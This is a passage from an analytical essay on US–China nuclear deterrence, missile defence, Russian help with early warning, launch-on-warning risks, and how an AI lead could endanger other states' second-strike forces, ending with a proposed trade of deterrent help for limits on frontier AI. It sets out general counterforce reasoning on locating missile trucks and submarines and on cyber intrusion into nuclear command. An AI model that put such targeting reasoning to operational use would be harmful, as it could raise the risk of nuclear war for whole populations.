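
*N* × *s* − *d*

or zero if this is negative. Suppose the defence can stop ten missiles and a fifth of China's 20 survive. Four are left and the defence stops them all. If China builds 80 missiles of the same kind, 16 survive and six get through. If it keeps 20 but makes them mobile, so that four-fifths survive, six also get through. The two forces are equally good at retaliating, but if China fired first, 70 missiles would get through in one case and only ten in the other. Washington could therefore have welcomed mobile missiles and still objected to large numbers. China was developing mobile missiles at the time, but the officials' published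 comments did not draw this distinction.

Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called the idea "absolutely absurd" and expected India to respond to any Chinese build-up. CBS News' *China May See Star Wars Plans* reported that Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who had just returned from China, also questioned whether strengthening its nuclear position was wise. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had already told reporters that no deal was on offer, but according to The Independent she did not go as far as saying that the United States would oppose a build-up.

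Two days later, the administration officially retreated, saying it would not try to win China over by telling it that the United States did not object to more missiles (White House, 2001, *Statement by the Press Secretary*). Officials would instead tell the Chinese that the build-up was unnecessary and bad for regional stability. Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary again, and his policy chief, Douglas Feith, denied any trade-off (Kellerhals, 2001, *Rumsfeld Says U.S. Does Not Approve of China's Nuclear Buildup*).

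The administration had changed its message to China much more than its policy. Rice still expected the build-up to continue, with or without missile defence, and nobody announced a plan to stop it. One senior official told reporters that a conversation about approving the build-up was unlikely, because "We don't have a script that says 'You may proceed'" (Taipei Times (2001)).

The United States therefore tolerated China's build-up without reassuring China. Boese reports in *U.S. Outlines Plans for Missile Defense Talks With China* that Chinese officials replied that they had received no formal proposal and still opposed the shield. China was paying for the missiles itself, so Washington could add only a clear statement that it accepted them. The uproar showed that such a statement would have hurt Bush politically at home, which might have made it more believable in Beijing.

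For nearly twenty years, the United States lost little by not objecting to China's build-up. Gill and Mulvenon thought that even if China tripled its long-range missiles, the balance would not fundamentally change, because a single American submarine carried more warheads than all of those missiles together. By 2010 China still had only about 200 warheads in total. But merely not objecting gave the United States no say in how far China would go. When China began to build much faster, Washington had nothing to withhold, unlike a donor that supplies spare parts.

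### Whether to say it aloud

Chinese strategists have long asked the United States to acknowledge publicly that the two countries are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and will remain so. This would be a more formal version of what Bush's officials decided not to say. *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (Santoro 2022) collects essays on the question by American, allied and Chinese specialists. Santoro describes a deadlock in which China wants the acknowledgement before it will talk seriously about nuclear forces, while the United States wants to talk first.

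The former Pentagon official Brad Roberts argued in that volume that the United States should accept its vulnerability to China as well as acknowledge it. Acknowledging vulnerability only requires stating a fact about the two forces, while accepting it also requires avoiding weapons that would destroy the other side's confidence in its ability to retaliate. The United States accepted vulnerability to the Soviet Union when it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 and rejects vulnerability to North Korea, but it has avoided choosing either position on China.

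Roberts thought the United States had no real choice but to accept its vulnerability to China, because even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave China other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. He also wanted to remove a Chinese reason to fire first. Beijing worries that American conventional weapons could destroy most of its missiles and that missile defences could stop the rest, so in a crisis it might use its missiles before that happened. He would keep American nuclear forces second to none, but would not build long-range conventional weapons and defences that together deprived China of the ability to retaliate. Perkovich (2022), in *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, also wanted Washington to treat vulnerability as a fact and a necessary policy. He pointed out that Washington had invited China to talk for years but had never shown interest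 in anything like parity or in significant limits on missile defence.

Supporters disagree about how much an acknowledgement would calm the competition. The Chinese analyst Tong Zhao thought it would help defuse an arms race. Roberts wished that were so but doubted it. He wrote that a clear answer might have eased Chinese fears in 2001, but that American reassurances had little credibility in Beijing by 2022. He favored accepting vulnerability mainly because he thought the United States could not compete sensibly until it knew what it was competing for.

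Matthew Costlow argued against such a declaration in the same volume. He asked what exactly the United States would be declaring itself vulnerable to, since it could be the loss of ten cities or of a hundred. China might also insist on being able to destroy them even after an American first strike. Each government would prefer the definition that favoured its own weapons. China has the smaller arsenal, so only China could plausibly accuse the other side of trying to escape vulnerability.

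Costlow also noted that the United States had never acknowledged vulnerability since China's first test in 1964, yet the Chinese arsenal grew slowly for decades and then suddenly expanded. American silence was constant throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the sudden expansion. But the fear behind China's request could still have contributed, since China had become rich enough to act on it and American conventional weapons and defences had improved.

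His stronger evidence is that every administration since Bush's had told China that the shield was meant for rogue states, and China had not believed it. There is little reason to expect China to believe a broader statement. An acknowledgement, like other pledges of restraint, is weak because it leaves Chinese missiles as easy to destroy as before. Binding limits on American interceptors would change more, but they would be much harder to get. Perkovich doubted that the Senate would ratify any arms control treaty with China that did not favour the United States.

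### What the allies would hear

The Japanese objection rests on the stability-instability paradox. If two countries are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each may think it safer to start a smaller conflict. Masashi Murano, who wrote the Japanese chapter in Santoro's volume, feared that an acknowledgement would encourage China in the East and South China Seas. China's coast guard was already more than twice the size of Japan's and was chasing Japanese fishing boats. Another Japanese analyst, Sugio Takahashi, cited as a precedent the United States' acceptance of vulnerability to the Soviet Union in 1972, which was followed by a decade of Soviet build-up, the invasion of Afghanistan and a crisis over nuclear missiles in Europe.

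According to Seong-ho Sheen, South Koreans had hardly discussed the question because they worried more about North Korea. He thought they would welcome anything that slowed China's build-up, but would be alarmed if Chinese objections made Washington less willing to help them in a war with North Korea. Murano saw a more direct problem for both countries, because limits on the American missile shield that reassured China would also make it easier for North Korea to threaten American cities.

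Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, so it has even more reason to pay attention to Washington's tone. Costlow expected all these governments to take an acknowledgement as a sign that Washington was unable or unwilling to resist Chinese threats. Even if the allies already knew American cities were vulnerable, they would wonder why a president had chosen to announce it.

The danger this objection describes exists with or without the announcement. Murano himself concluded that China would become more confident and assertive whatever Washington said. If the United States cannot disarm China, its protection of Japan already depends on conventional forces and on its willingness to take risks. An acknowledgement would still give something up, because China cannot be quite sure that the United States lacks the means to disarm it, and that doubt may help to restrain Beijing. Lewis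 Dunn's proposal in the same volume deals with this best. He would make acceptance part of a package of measures to reduce nuclear risks, negotiated in official talks, and would reject it if the talks failed. But China demands that the acknowledgement come first.

### More missiles and a bigger shield

The two governments kept building while the specialists argued. In 2021 analysts found more than 250 new missile silos in China. Early in 2022 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that China had 350 warheads and the United States 5,428. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s and still expected it to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

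The United States defends its homeland against long-range missiles with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far larger shield, now called Golden Dome. His order covered attacks by major powers as well as rogue states, so it dropped the assurance that every administration had given China since 2001. That May he said the shield would cost about $175 billion and take about three years. In late 2026 it is not yet a working defence. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026, and China was never part of it.

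China's build-up has probably given it enough warheads to overwhelm the existing American missile defence. If the United States fires four interceptors at each incoming warhead, its 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads. If 300 Chinese warheads can reach the United States and one in ten survives a first strike, China could retaliate with 30. At the same survival rate, it would have had two left in 2001.

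China has its larger force and the United States is building a shield, so the bargain that Bush's officials denied has come about, though neither country has agreed to tolerate what the other is doing. If Golden Dome works even partly, *d* will rise, and China will have a reason to raise *N* again.

### Russian help with warning

Many of China's new missiles sit in fixed silos, which an attacker can find and target, so early warning of an attack is especially valuable. On 3 October 2019, at the Valdai Club's annual conference in Sochi, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was helping China create a missile-attack warning system. He said it would dramatically increase China's defence capability, because only Russia and the United States had such a system (Bloomberg's *Putin Says Russia Is Helping China Build Missile Warning System*).

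Little else is confirmed. *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* (Dahlgren, 2019) reported that China had several long-range radars but no national warning system like the Russian or American one, and that the details of the arrangement were unknown. Russian press reports described a software contract worth about $60 million with Vympel, a company that works on Russia's own system. That sum could pay for software and advice, but not for a network of satellites and radars. The two militaries had also practised missile defence together in computer simulations in 2016 and 2017.

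It is not publicly known whether Russia also supplied radar designs or satellite sensors, and there is no public evidence that it shares live warning data with China. Such data could be useful because American missiles fired at China from the Great Plains could pass over Russian territory, so Russian radars might detect them earlier than Chinese ones. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report, Chinese satellites can detect a launch within about 90 seconds and get an alert to commanders within three or four minutes. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this capability China owes to Russia.

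Russian help probably saved China time, because Russian engineers had spent decades learning how such a system fails and could help Chinese engineers avoid some of their mistakes. Russia got money and a closer partner, and it made things harder for the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tacit Alliance* (2019) judged that Russia lost virtually nothing in security. Duchâtel, in *How China is relying on Russia to achieve ‘strategic stability’*, asked whether Russia might be undermining its own nuclear superiority over China. To some extent it was, because a satellite that can detect American launches can be made to watch for Russian ones too. But Russia has thousands of warheads and no obvious reason to attack China, and its engineers may know the weak points of whatever they helped to design.

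Russia gave this help without a defence treaty with China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Exports Its Missile Early Warning Knowhow to China* reported that Putin spoke of an "allied relationship", but neither country has promised to fight for the other. Their 2001 friendship treaty obliges them only to consult if one of them faces a threat. American law allowed nuclear sharing with Britain only because the two countries belonged to a common defence. For Russia and China, a common rival was enough. It also made their cooperation easier than the American attempts to share warning data with Moscow. China mainly wanted warning of an American attack, so it did not have to rely on help from the country it feared most.

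### Firing before impact

Missiles in fixed silos cannot be hidden, but a state that detects an attack in time can launch them before the enemy's warheads land, which is called launch on warning.

The time a leader has to decide depends on where the attack comes from. Suppose the alert takes four minutes to reach the leadership, and sending the order and launching the missiles takes another six. The leader then has 20 minutes to decide if the attacking missile flies for 30 minutes, but two minutes if it comes from a submarine 12 minutes away.

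In return for this protection, the owner risks starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Let *f* be the number of serious false alarms in a year, and *e* the chance that the leader fires in response to one. The yearly risk of an accidental launch is then about *f* × *e*. With one serious false alarm every five years and a 1% chance of firing each time, the risk is 0.2% a year, or about 6% over 30 years. To justify that risk, launch on warning would have to reduce the yearly risk of a real attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. In a quiet year, the risk of a deliberate disarming attack may already be below 0.2%. In a crisis over Taiwan it would be higher, but leaders would also be more likely to believe a false alarm.

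If China launched on a false warning, it would also accidentally break its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, though it could argue that launching on a correct warning keeps the promise. The sensors also cannot show whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. Murano warned that if Japan and the United States used conventional weapons against Chinese missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, China might think they were attacking its nuclear force. With launch on warning, China might respond with nuclear weapons before any of the incoming missiles had landed.

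China's leaders could avoid much of this danger by waiting for the first explosion before retaliating. They might lose the silos, but they also have missiles on trucks and submarines. Soviet and American leaders could have waited too, but both kept their silo missiles ready to fire on warning.

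## 2025 and 2026: what an AI lead could do to other states' deterrents

Chinese military researchers fear that American AI will leave their leaders even less time to decide whether to fire. The New York Times reviewed more than a hundred recent studies from Chinese military and civilian institutes. According to Al Bayan's Arabic summary of the review, *Beijing Sounds the Alarm* (2026), the researchers fear that AI could cut decision time in a nuclear crisis from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. If American computers could find and track China's missiles well enough to destroy them in a first strike, Beijing would have to launch on warning or risk losing its arsenal. The studies document China's fears well but are weak evidence of what American AI can do. No government has publicly shown that it can find all of a major rival's nuclear weapons, with or without AI.

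Forecasters disagree about whether an AI lead will ever undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, forecast that second-strike capabilities will probably survive, because physics makes hidden weapons hard to find and threatened states will take countermeasures. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) forecast that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s, because AI would make the necessary satellites, weapons and defences much cheaper.

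They disagree partly because they set different standards for a successful strike. Winter-Levy thinks an attacker must be nearly certain of destroying everything, since a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* requires only that the strike destroy almost all of the weapons and that the attacker avoid unacceptable damage in return, so missile defences could intercept the few that survive. Winter-Levy pointed out that how much damage is unacceptable is a political question. The two standards would be almost the same for a president who felt as McNamara did in 1962, when he privately decided that one warhead on one American city was too many.

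### How long a state stays exposed

In Winter-Levy's view, the outcome depends mainly on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt to it. Let *b* be the time an attacker needs to turn a breakthrough into a usable attack, *n* the time before its rival notices the danger, and *r* the time the rival then needs to fix the weakness. The rival is exposed for

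*n* + *r* − *b*

or not at all if this is negative. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attacker needs one year to start using software that finds missile trucks, and that its rival takes three years to notice and one year to respond. The rival is then exposed for three years. If somebody warns it on the day of the breakthrough, it is never exposed.

The breakthroughs that an attacker could use soonest may also be the hardest to notice. Winter-Levy observed that a rival might see no sign that the United States had become much better at processing the intelligence it already collects. It would notice American sensors spread across an ocean or an enormous missile defence, and these would take years to build.

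Governments also adopt new technology more slowly than laboratories produce it, because they have to test it, rewrite their war plans and persuade leaders to trust it. Lalwani doubted that a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. These delays lengthen *b*, but a state that depends on them is relying on its rival's caution. Winter-Levy and Lalwani said that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusions.

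### Missile trucks

AI is well suited to finding missile trucks. Governments already have more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. They can train software to recognise the trucks using pictures they already have, some of them from public parades.

Faster recognition shrinks the area an attacker has to bombard. Suppose a truck moves at 40 km/h, the attacker's latest picture of it is 30 minutes old, and a missile takes another 15 minutes to arrive. The truck could then be anywhere within 30 km of where it was pictured, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI reduces the age of the picture to zero, the area falls to about 310 square kilometres. It can't fall further unless the missile flies faster or receives new information on the way. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, similarly wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the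 Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that knowing where a truck is at one moment isn't enough, because the information has to reach the weapon and the weapon has to reach the truck.

The owner can do a lot without advanced technology. In the example, doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in, though driving faster also makes it more likely that a truck carrying a nuclear missile will crash. Lalwani mentioned decoy vehicles and netting over roads, and said that in a crisis a state might attack the satellites, though this would be provocative. A state could probably put up netting and build simple decoys within months.

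A state that lags in AI would have trouble finding out whether these measures work, because it can test its decoys against its own software but not against the better software its rival may have. A donor with such software could tell it which decoys fail, which could prevent years of false confidence. The recipient could then make the changes itself, without showing the donor where the trucks are.

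### Submarines

Submarines are harder than trucks to find and to replace. To find them, an AI system might combine faint signals from sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites that search for wakes on the surface. Pimpale forecasts that large groups of radar satellites could expose many submarines, with help from satellites that use light pulses and can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Satellites would only find submarines temporarily, so underwater drones would then have to follow them. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

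Horowitz thinks the drones are a weak point in such plans. They have to be quiet, last a long time and report what they find, but small vehicles carry little power and communicating underwater is difficult. Better software doesn't solve either problem. Russia and China keep many of their submarines near home, which narrows the search, but an attacker would have to put its sensors in waters that the defender patrols. Defenders can jam sensors or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cited a forecast by the analyst Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

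In a thought experiment in *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues at OpenAI (2026) supposed that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Sensing would then make a century of progress in ten years. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing would be fifty years ahead of the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's life.

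The tenfold rate is an assumption, and the paper says nobody can yet quantify how much AI will speed up such research. It still calls the example "not purely speculative", because researchers already use AI to pick out magnetic signals and to look for superconductors that could make sensitive detectors more practical. No superconductor breakthrough has been confirmed. If AI also sped up research into quieter submarines, that would remove some of the danger, but only for states that had the AI.

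The Cold War suggests that adapting could take a long time. Winter-Levy cited research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Moscow learned about the problem partly from John Walker, an American navy communications specialist who sold it secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. Even after learning about the problem, Moscow needed years to build quieter submarines.

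A navy can change its patrol areas or add decoys within months, but a new class of submarine takes more than a decade. Suppose a new detection method takes three years to field, and the defender notices after one year and then needs 15 years to build submarines that defeat it. The defender's existing submarines would be exposed for 13 years. A warning on the first day would shorten that period by only one year, while technical advice that cut the work from 15 years to ten would shorten it by five. Outside help could therefore be especially valuable for submarines, but the donor would have to reveal more to provide it.

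### Warning and command

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), it is extremely difficult to imagine an attack that would destroy a large fraction of American nuclear forces. The paper treats an attack that kills the president and other leaders as a particular concern. The United States has procedures for launch on warning and aircraft from which its leaders could keep operating. A smaller nuclear state may have fewer places from which anyone could order retaliation.

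Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. AI might help an attacker get into warning systems or delay orders, and even a short delay could give the attacker more time to find submarines and trucks. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws as a reason to expect confusion and delay. He adds that a delay of a few minutes could matter because missiles fired from a submarine on a low, fast path can cover 2,000 km in ten minutes.

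American planners are already interested in stopping missiles before they take off, an approach called "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article from June 2026, reports that AI is being added to the systems that predict launches and identify what an attacker could disable beforehand. American officials may see this as defence against a first strike, but foreign officials could reasonably see it as preparation for disarming their countries.

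The success of these operations would still be very uncertain. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and other nuclear states also have backups, some of which don't depend on digital technology. An attacker would need to stay inside the networks undetected for a long time, and could not rehearse the attack on the real ones. If the owner discovered the intrusion, it might think a nuclear strike was about to begin.

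A state that knows about a software flaw can often fix it within weeks or months, but replacing a whole command network takes years. A state can review its own systems without giving foreigners access, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called in September 2026 for every nuclear-armed state to do so with AI in mind. A donor could speed up the work by disclosing flaws in widely used software without asking who uses it. Persuading the recipient to install the donor's own software would be much harder, because the recipient would worry about a backdoor, as Pakistan did with American weapon locks.

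A government that fears losing contact with its forces can also let local commanders fire without further orders. This protects its ability to retaliate and takes only days to put in place, but it makes everyone less safe by raising the risk that someone fires by mistake.

### Cheaper satellites, weapons and defences

Pimpale mainly argues that nobody has been able to carry out a disarming strike because meeting all the requirements at once has been too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender loses because it must spend ten dollars for every dollar its opponent spends on missiles. He forecasts that if AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, military hardware could cost about a tenth as much by the mid-2030s. A leading state could then afford large groups of satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors in space,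 while its rival still paid the old prices.

His example requires a larger drop in price than his forecast provides. He says it becomes rational to build more interceptors once they cost $100,000 each, a hundredth of the original price. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor cost as much as the missile it has to stop.

The tenfold cut would itself be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28 to 48% of their total on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51% on producing what they sold. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could fall a long way. A satellite's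 star tracker can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price includes testing and research spread over few sales. But a tenfold saving would require AI to transform the suppliers and much of the factory too.

Even cheap interceptors might not be enough. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay on AI and deterrence, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because orbiting interceptors are over the wrong part of the world most of the time. At $100,000 each, 1,600 would cost $160 million, probably still more than the missile. The same interceptors could also stop missiles launched at other times, but a country could fire many at once from a small area. Winter-Levy added that decoys are cheap and that a state can run misleading missile tests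 to spoil the data its rival uses to train software.

As with Reagan's proposed shield, though, the defence would only have to stop the weapons that survived a first strike. Pimpale also expects smaller warheads to suffice as missiles become more accurate, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. He thinks leaders would then be less reluctant to attack. Tens of thousands of deaths would still be a catastrophe, and the attacker would be risking its own cities on untested equipment.

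A threatened state can respond by building more launchers. China's new silos show that a rich country can add hundreds within a few years, and a missile defence takes long enough to build that rivals will notice it before it is finished. The forum essay forecasts that China could probably keep up because it has its own AI industry, but that Russia could do so only if another country supplied it with AI. It describes smaller nuclear powers as the most exposed, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

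One piece of advice would not help for long if the attacker's costs kept falling. The threatened state would need repeated help, or access to the AI that was lowering those costs. Any state that agreed to limit its own frontier AI would be choosing this position, and without continuing help, keeping the agreement could make its deterrent less secure.

### Why insecure states might automate

Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second strike affects how it will use AI. Automation can make nuclear forces faster and let them operate for longer, but it can also make them less reliable. A state that already expects its weapons to survive has little reason to accept lower reliability, but one that fears a disarming strike might accept it, just as it might accept the risks of launch on warning.

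Nobody has data from real nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated ones, and it might fail in unfamiliar situations. People also tend to trust machines too much, especially when a technology is new. Horowitz expects this overconfidence to fade with experience, but a frightened government may deploy a warning system before then.

The best-known precedent for automating nuclear command is Perimeter, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand". Accounts differ, but most suggest that it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. It did not use modern AI. The Soviet Union already had missile submarines that could retaliate, so its concern was probably the survival of its leaders. Protecting submarines and silos may therefore do little to discourage automation if the command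 system remains vulnerable.

Horowitz admits that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, but some examples fit his argument. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI at the core of nuclear decisions. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June 2026 interview in War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by automation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) likewise suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

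These examples have other explanations. Russia has thousands of warheads, so its interest in Poseidon may have little to do with doubts about its second strike. Horowitz himself points out that autocrats may like automation because they don't trust their soldiers, and Russia and North Korea are both autocracies. China is a partial counterexample, because its leaders worry about the survival of their forces, yet in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make and would be hard to verify. No official talks on the subject followed, according to Actualno's *American AI Could Destroy Chinese Nuclear Missiles* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of the New York Times review.

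A state with a secure deterrent might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this on British members of Parliament and the public, who read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Participants considered the threat more credible, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system was to carry it out. The experiment doesn't show that Russia would build such a system, but helping Russia protect its deterrent would not remove this reason to build one.

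If Horowitz is right even in part, a leading AI state has a selfish reason to help its rivals feel secure. A false alarm in a rival's automated system could trigger a strike that destroys the leader's cities, whether or not the leader ever planned to attack. A rival might also act before the AI lead grows. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the possibility that foreign governments, fearing for their countries' survival, would risk nuclear war to stop the United States from acquiring powerful AI. Pruet and colleagues reason that a state is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to adapt. Help that sped up the adaptation would support that belief, provided the recipient trusted the help.

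Insecurity could also make agreements harder to reach. Horowitz expects states that doubt their second strikes to be less willing to promise human control over nuclear launches, because they may want the protection of an automatic response. He thinks states may most easily agree on a modern equivalent of PALs, in which they share technology or good practice that makes AI safer without making it more capable, though he says it is still unclear how this could work technically.

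## An offer to states that limit frontier AI: contents, tests and objections

Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for trading help with a nuclear deterrent for limits on frontier AI, although one may exist outside the best-known work on AI agreements. The analysis below of how such an offer might work is therefore based on the nuclear record and several similar proposals.

### Neighbouring proposals

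The closest analysis of such an offer is *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), which models technology races. It describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, with each side keeping it out of self-interest. When the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. This makes sense for AI, because a state far behind gives up little by stopping, so the leader has no reason to share discoveries with it. A state that is nearly level may prefer to race.

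In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It suggested attracting other countries with benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". The main text doesn't define "security", which could mean an alliance, a promise not to attack, or help with a deterrent.

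Under MIRI's plan the two leaders would also stop, so no other country's deterrent would have to keep up with a growing AI lead. In the trade considered here, the donor keeps developing frontier AI while the recipient doesn't, so the recipient takes a larger risk and can reasonably ask for more.

Diplomacy has not gone in this direction. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump claimed a lead of at least a year over China and said "I'm not looking to open it up". Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the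 presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, but he did not say how anyone would verify this pledge of restraint. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

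Trump, Xi and Putin also promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If the dialogue takes place, it would be a natural place to discuss help with deterrents, but none of the announced results mentions the idea.

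### A "PAL for AI" is a different idea

"PAL for AI" means sharing technology that makes AI itself safer, which is a different bargain despite the similar name. The idea goes back to Jason Matheny and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body he sat on, which reported in 2021. The reasoning follows the Soviet case of the early 1960s. An accident with a rival's AI could hurt Americans, as an unauthorised Soviet launch could have, so Washington might want the rival to have good safeguards.

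RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) drew this comparison and warned that technical help with safety could also make Chinese AI more capable. It suggested that risk management and incident reporting might be safer subjects. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also favoured shared protocols, as well as research into verification methods. The testing practices and incident alerts on the Shenzhen agenda are subjects of this kind.

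A PAL for AI goes to a state that is still building advanced AI, and the donor worries mainly that safety research will improve the rival's models. Help with a deterrent goes to a state that has agreed to stop, and the donor worries mainly about the military consequences. The two ideas overlap on verification, because a state receiving help with its deterrent would need a way to prove that it had stopped.

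### What to put in the offer

The easiest offer for a donor to make is not to oppose the recipient's own efforts to hide or harden its forces, and perhaps to lift sanctions on the materials it needs. China would concede little in return because it is already building what it wants, but a state under heavy sanctions would value the offer more. Without specific limits, the donor might end up accepting more accurate missiles as well as deeper tunnels, so it would do better to accept only named measures.

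General findings about vulnerability would be far more useful. The donor could build mock missile trucks from photographs of public parades, hide them under different kinds of netting, and report which ones its software found. A warning that a disguise fails is easier to check than an assurance that it works, because the donor can show how its software saw through the netting, while the recipient has to take an assurance on trust. A recipient that fears the donor should therefore want mostly warnings. Such warnings resemble the negative guidance that France asked for, but the recipient doesn't have to show anyone its designs.

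The donor would reveal roughly how good its software is, and it could not take the information back or control where it went. A report explaining how trucks show through netting could help Pakistan hide its trucks, but it could also help India find them. Handing over the detection software would be even riskier, because a program that tests decoys can also find real launchers.

Warning data are the easiest kind of help to withdraw. As with the centre planned for Moscow, they would do little to protect the recipient from the donor itself, even if the recipient had checked years of the donor's peacetime reports against its own radar. They could still give warning of an attack by a third country.

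Defensive cyber help would work best as ongoing reports about flaws in widely used software. The recipient could reproduce each flaw and write its own fix. The donor's intelligence agencies would resist, because reporting a flaw means giving up the chance to exploit it. Other states could also exploit the flaw until everyone had fixed it, so the donor would have to tell the software's makers first.

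An AI system that searched the recipient's own networks would find more flaws, but it would need access to some of the most secret computers in the country. Supplying it would also give advanced AI to a state that had just agreed to limit it. The donor could avoid both problems by using the AI at home to search software that anyone can obtain. The donor would then send each repair with a mathematical proof that the repaired code behaves as specified. The recipient could check the proof with a fairly small program of its own, although the proof would cover only the properties that someone had thought to specify.

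Anybody can inspect some of the equipment, such as netting, but sealed radios are very hard to check. The donor can also estimate from the size of an order roughly how many launchers the recipient wants to protect. Equipment that hides or hardens a force usually does little to help a state attack its enemy's nuclear forces. Quieter submarines are a partial exception, because one that can approach an enemy's coast unheard leaves the enemy's leaders less time to react.

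| Contents | What the donor reveals | Can the donor withdraw it? | Can the recipient check it? | Does it aid counterforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Nothing | Yes, but what the recipient has built remains | Only by watching the donor's conduct | Yes, if the recipient builds accurate missiles |
| General vulnerability findings | How well its software finds launchers | No | Warnings mostly, assurances hardly | Yes, if the recipient's rival gets them |
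| Warning data | What its sensors can see | At once | Only in peacetime | Very little |
| Reports of software flaws | How well it finds flaws | No | Yes | Until everyone has repaired the flaw |
| Equipment | How the equipment works | Only spare parts and servicing | Simple items only | Little, apart from quieter submarines |

The best choices for a recipient that fears the donor are reports of software flaws and warnings about disguises that fail. A donor could begin with those and add simple equipment later. It should leave out anything that improves missile accuracy, as Washington tried to do with France.

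### Is a promise safer than a gift?

A state choosing between help and a promise has to ask how far it distrusts the donor's word and how far it distrusts what the donor sends. In the earlier example of 50 launchers, the risk of losing them all, *u*, is about 36% without help. With help, the risk, *h*, is about 0.5%. Assume that the donor will attempt a disarming strike unless a pledge holds it back, and that it keeps its pledge with probability *k*. With a pledge and no help, the risk of total loss is

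(1 − *k*) × *u*

A pledge that is 90% reliable therefore leaves a risk of 3.6%.

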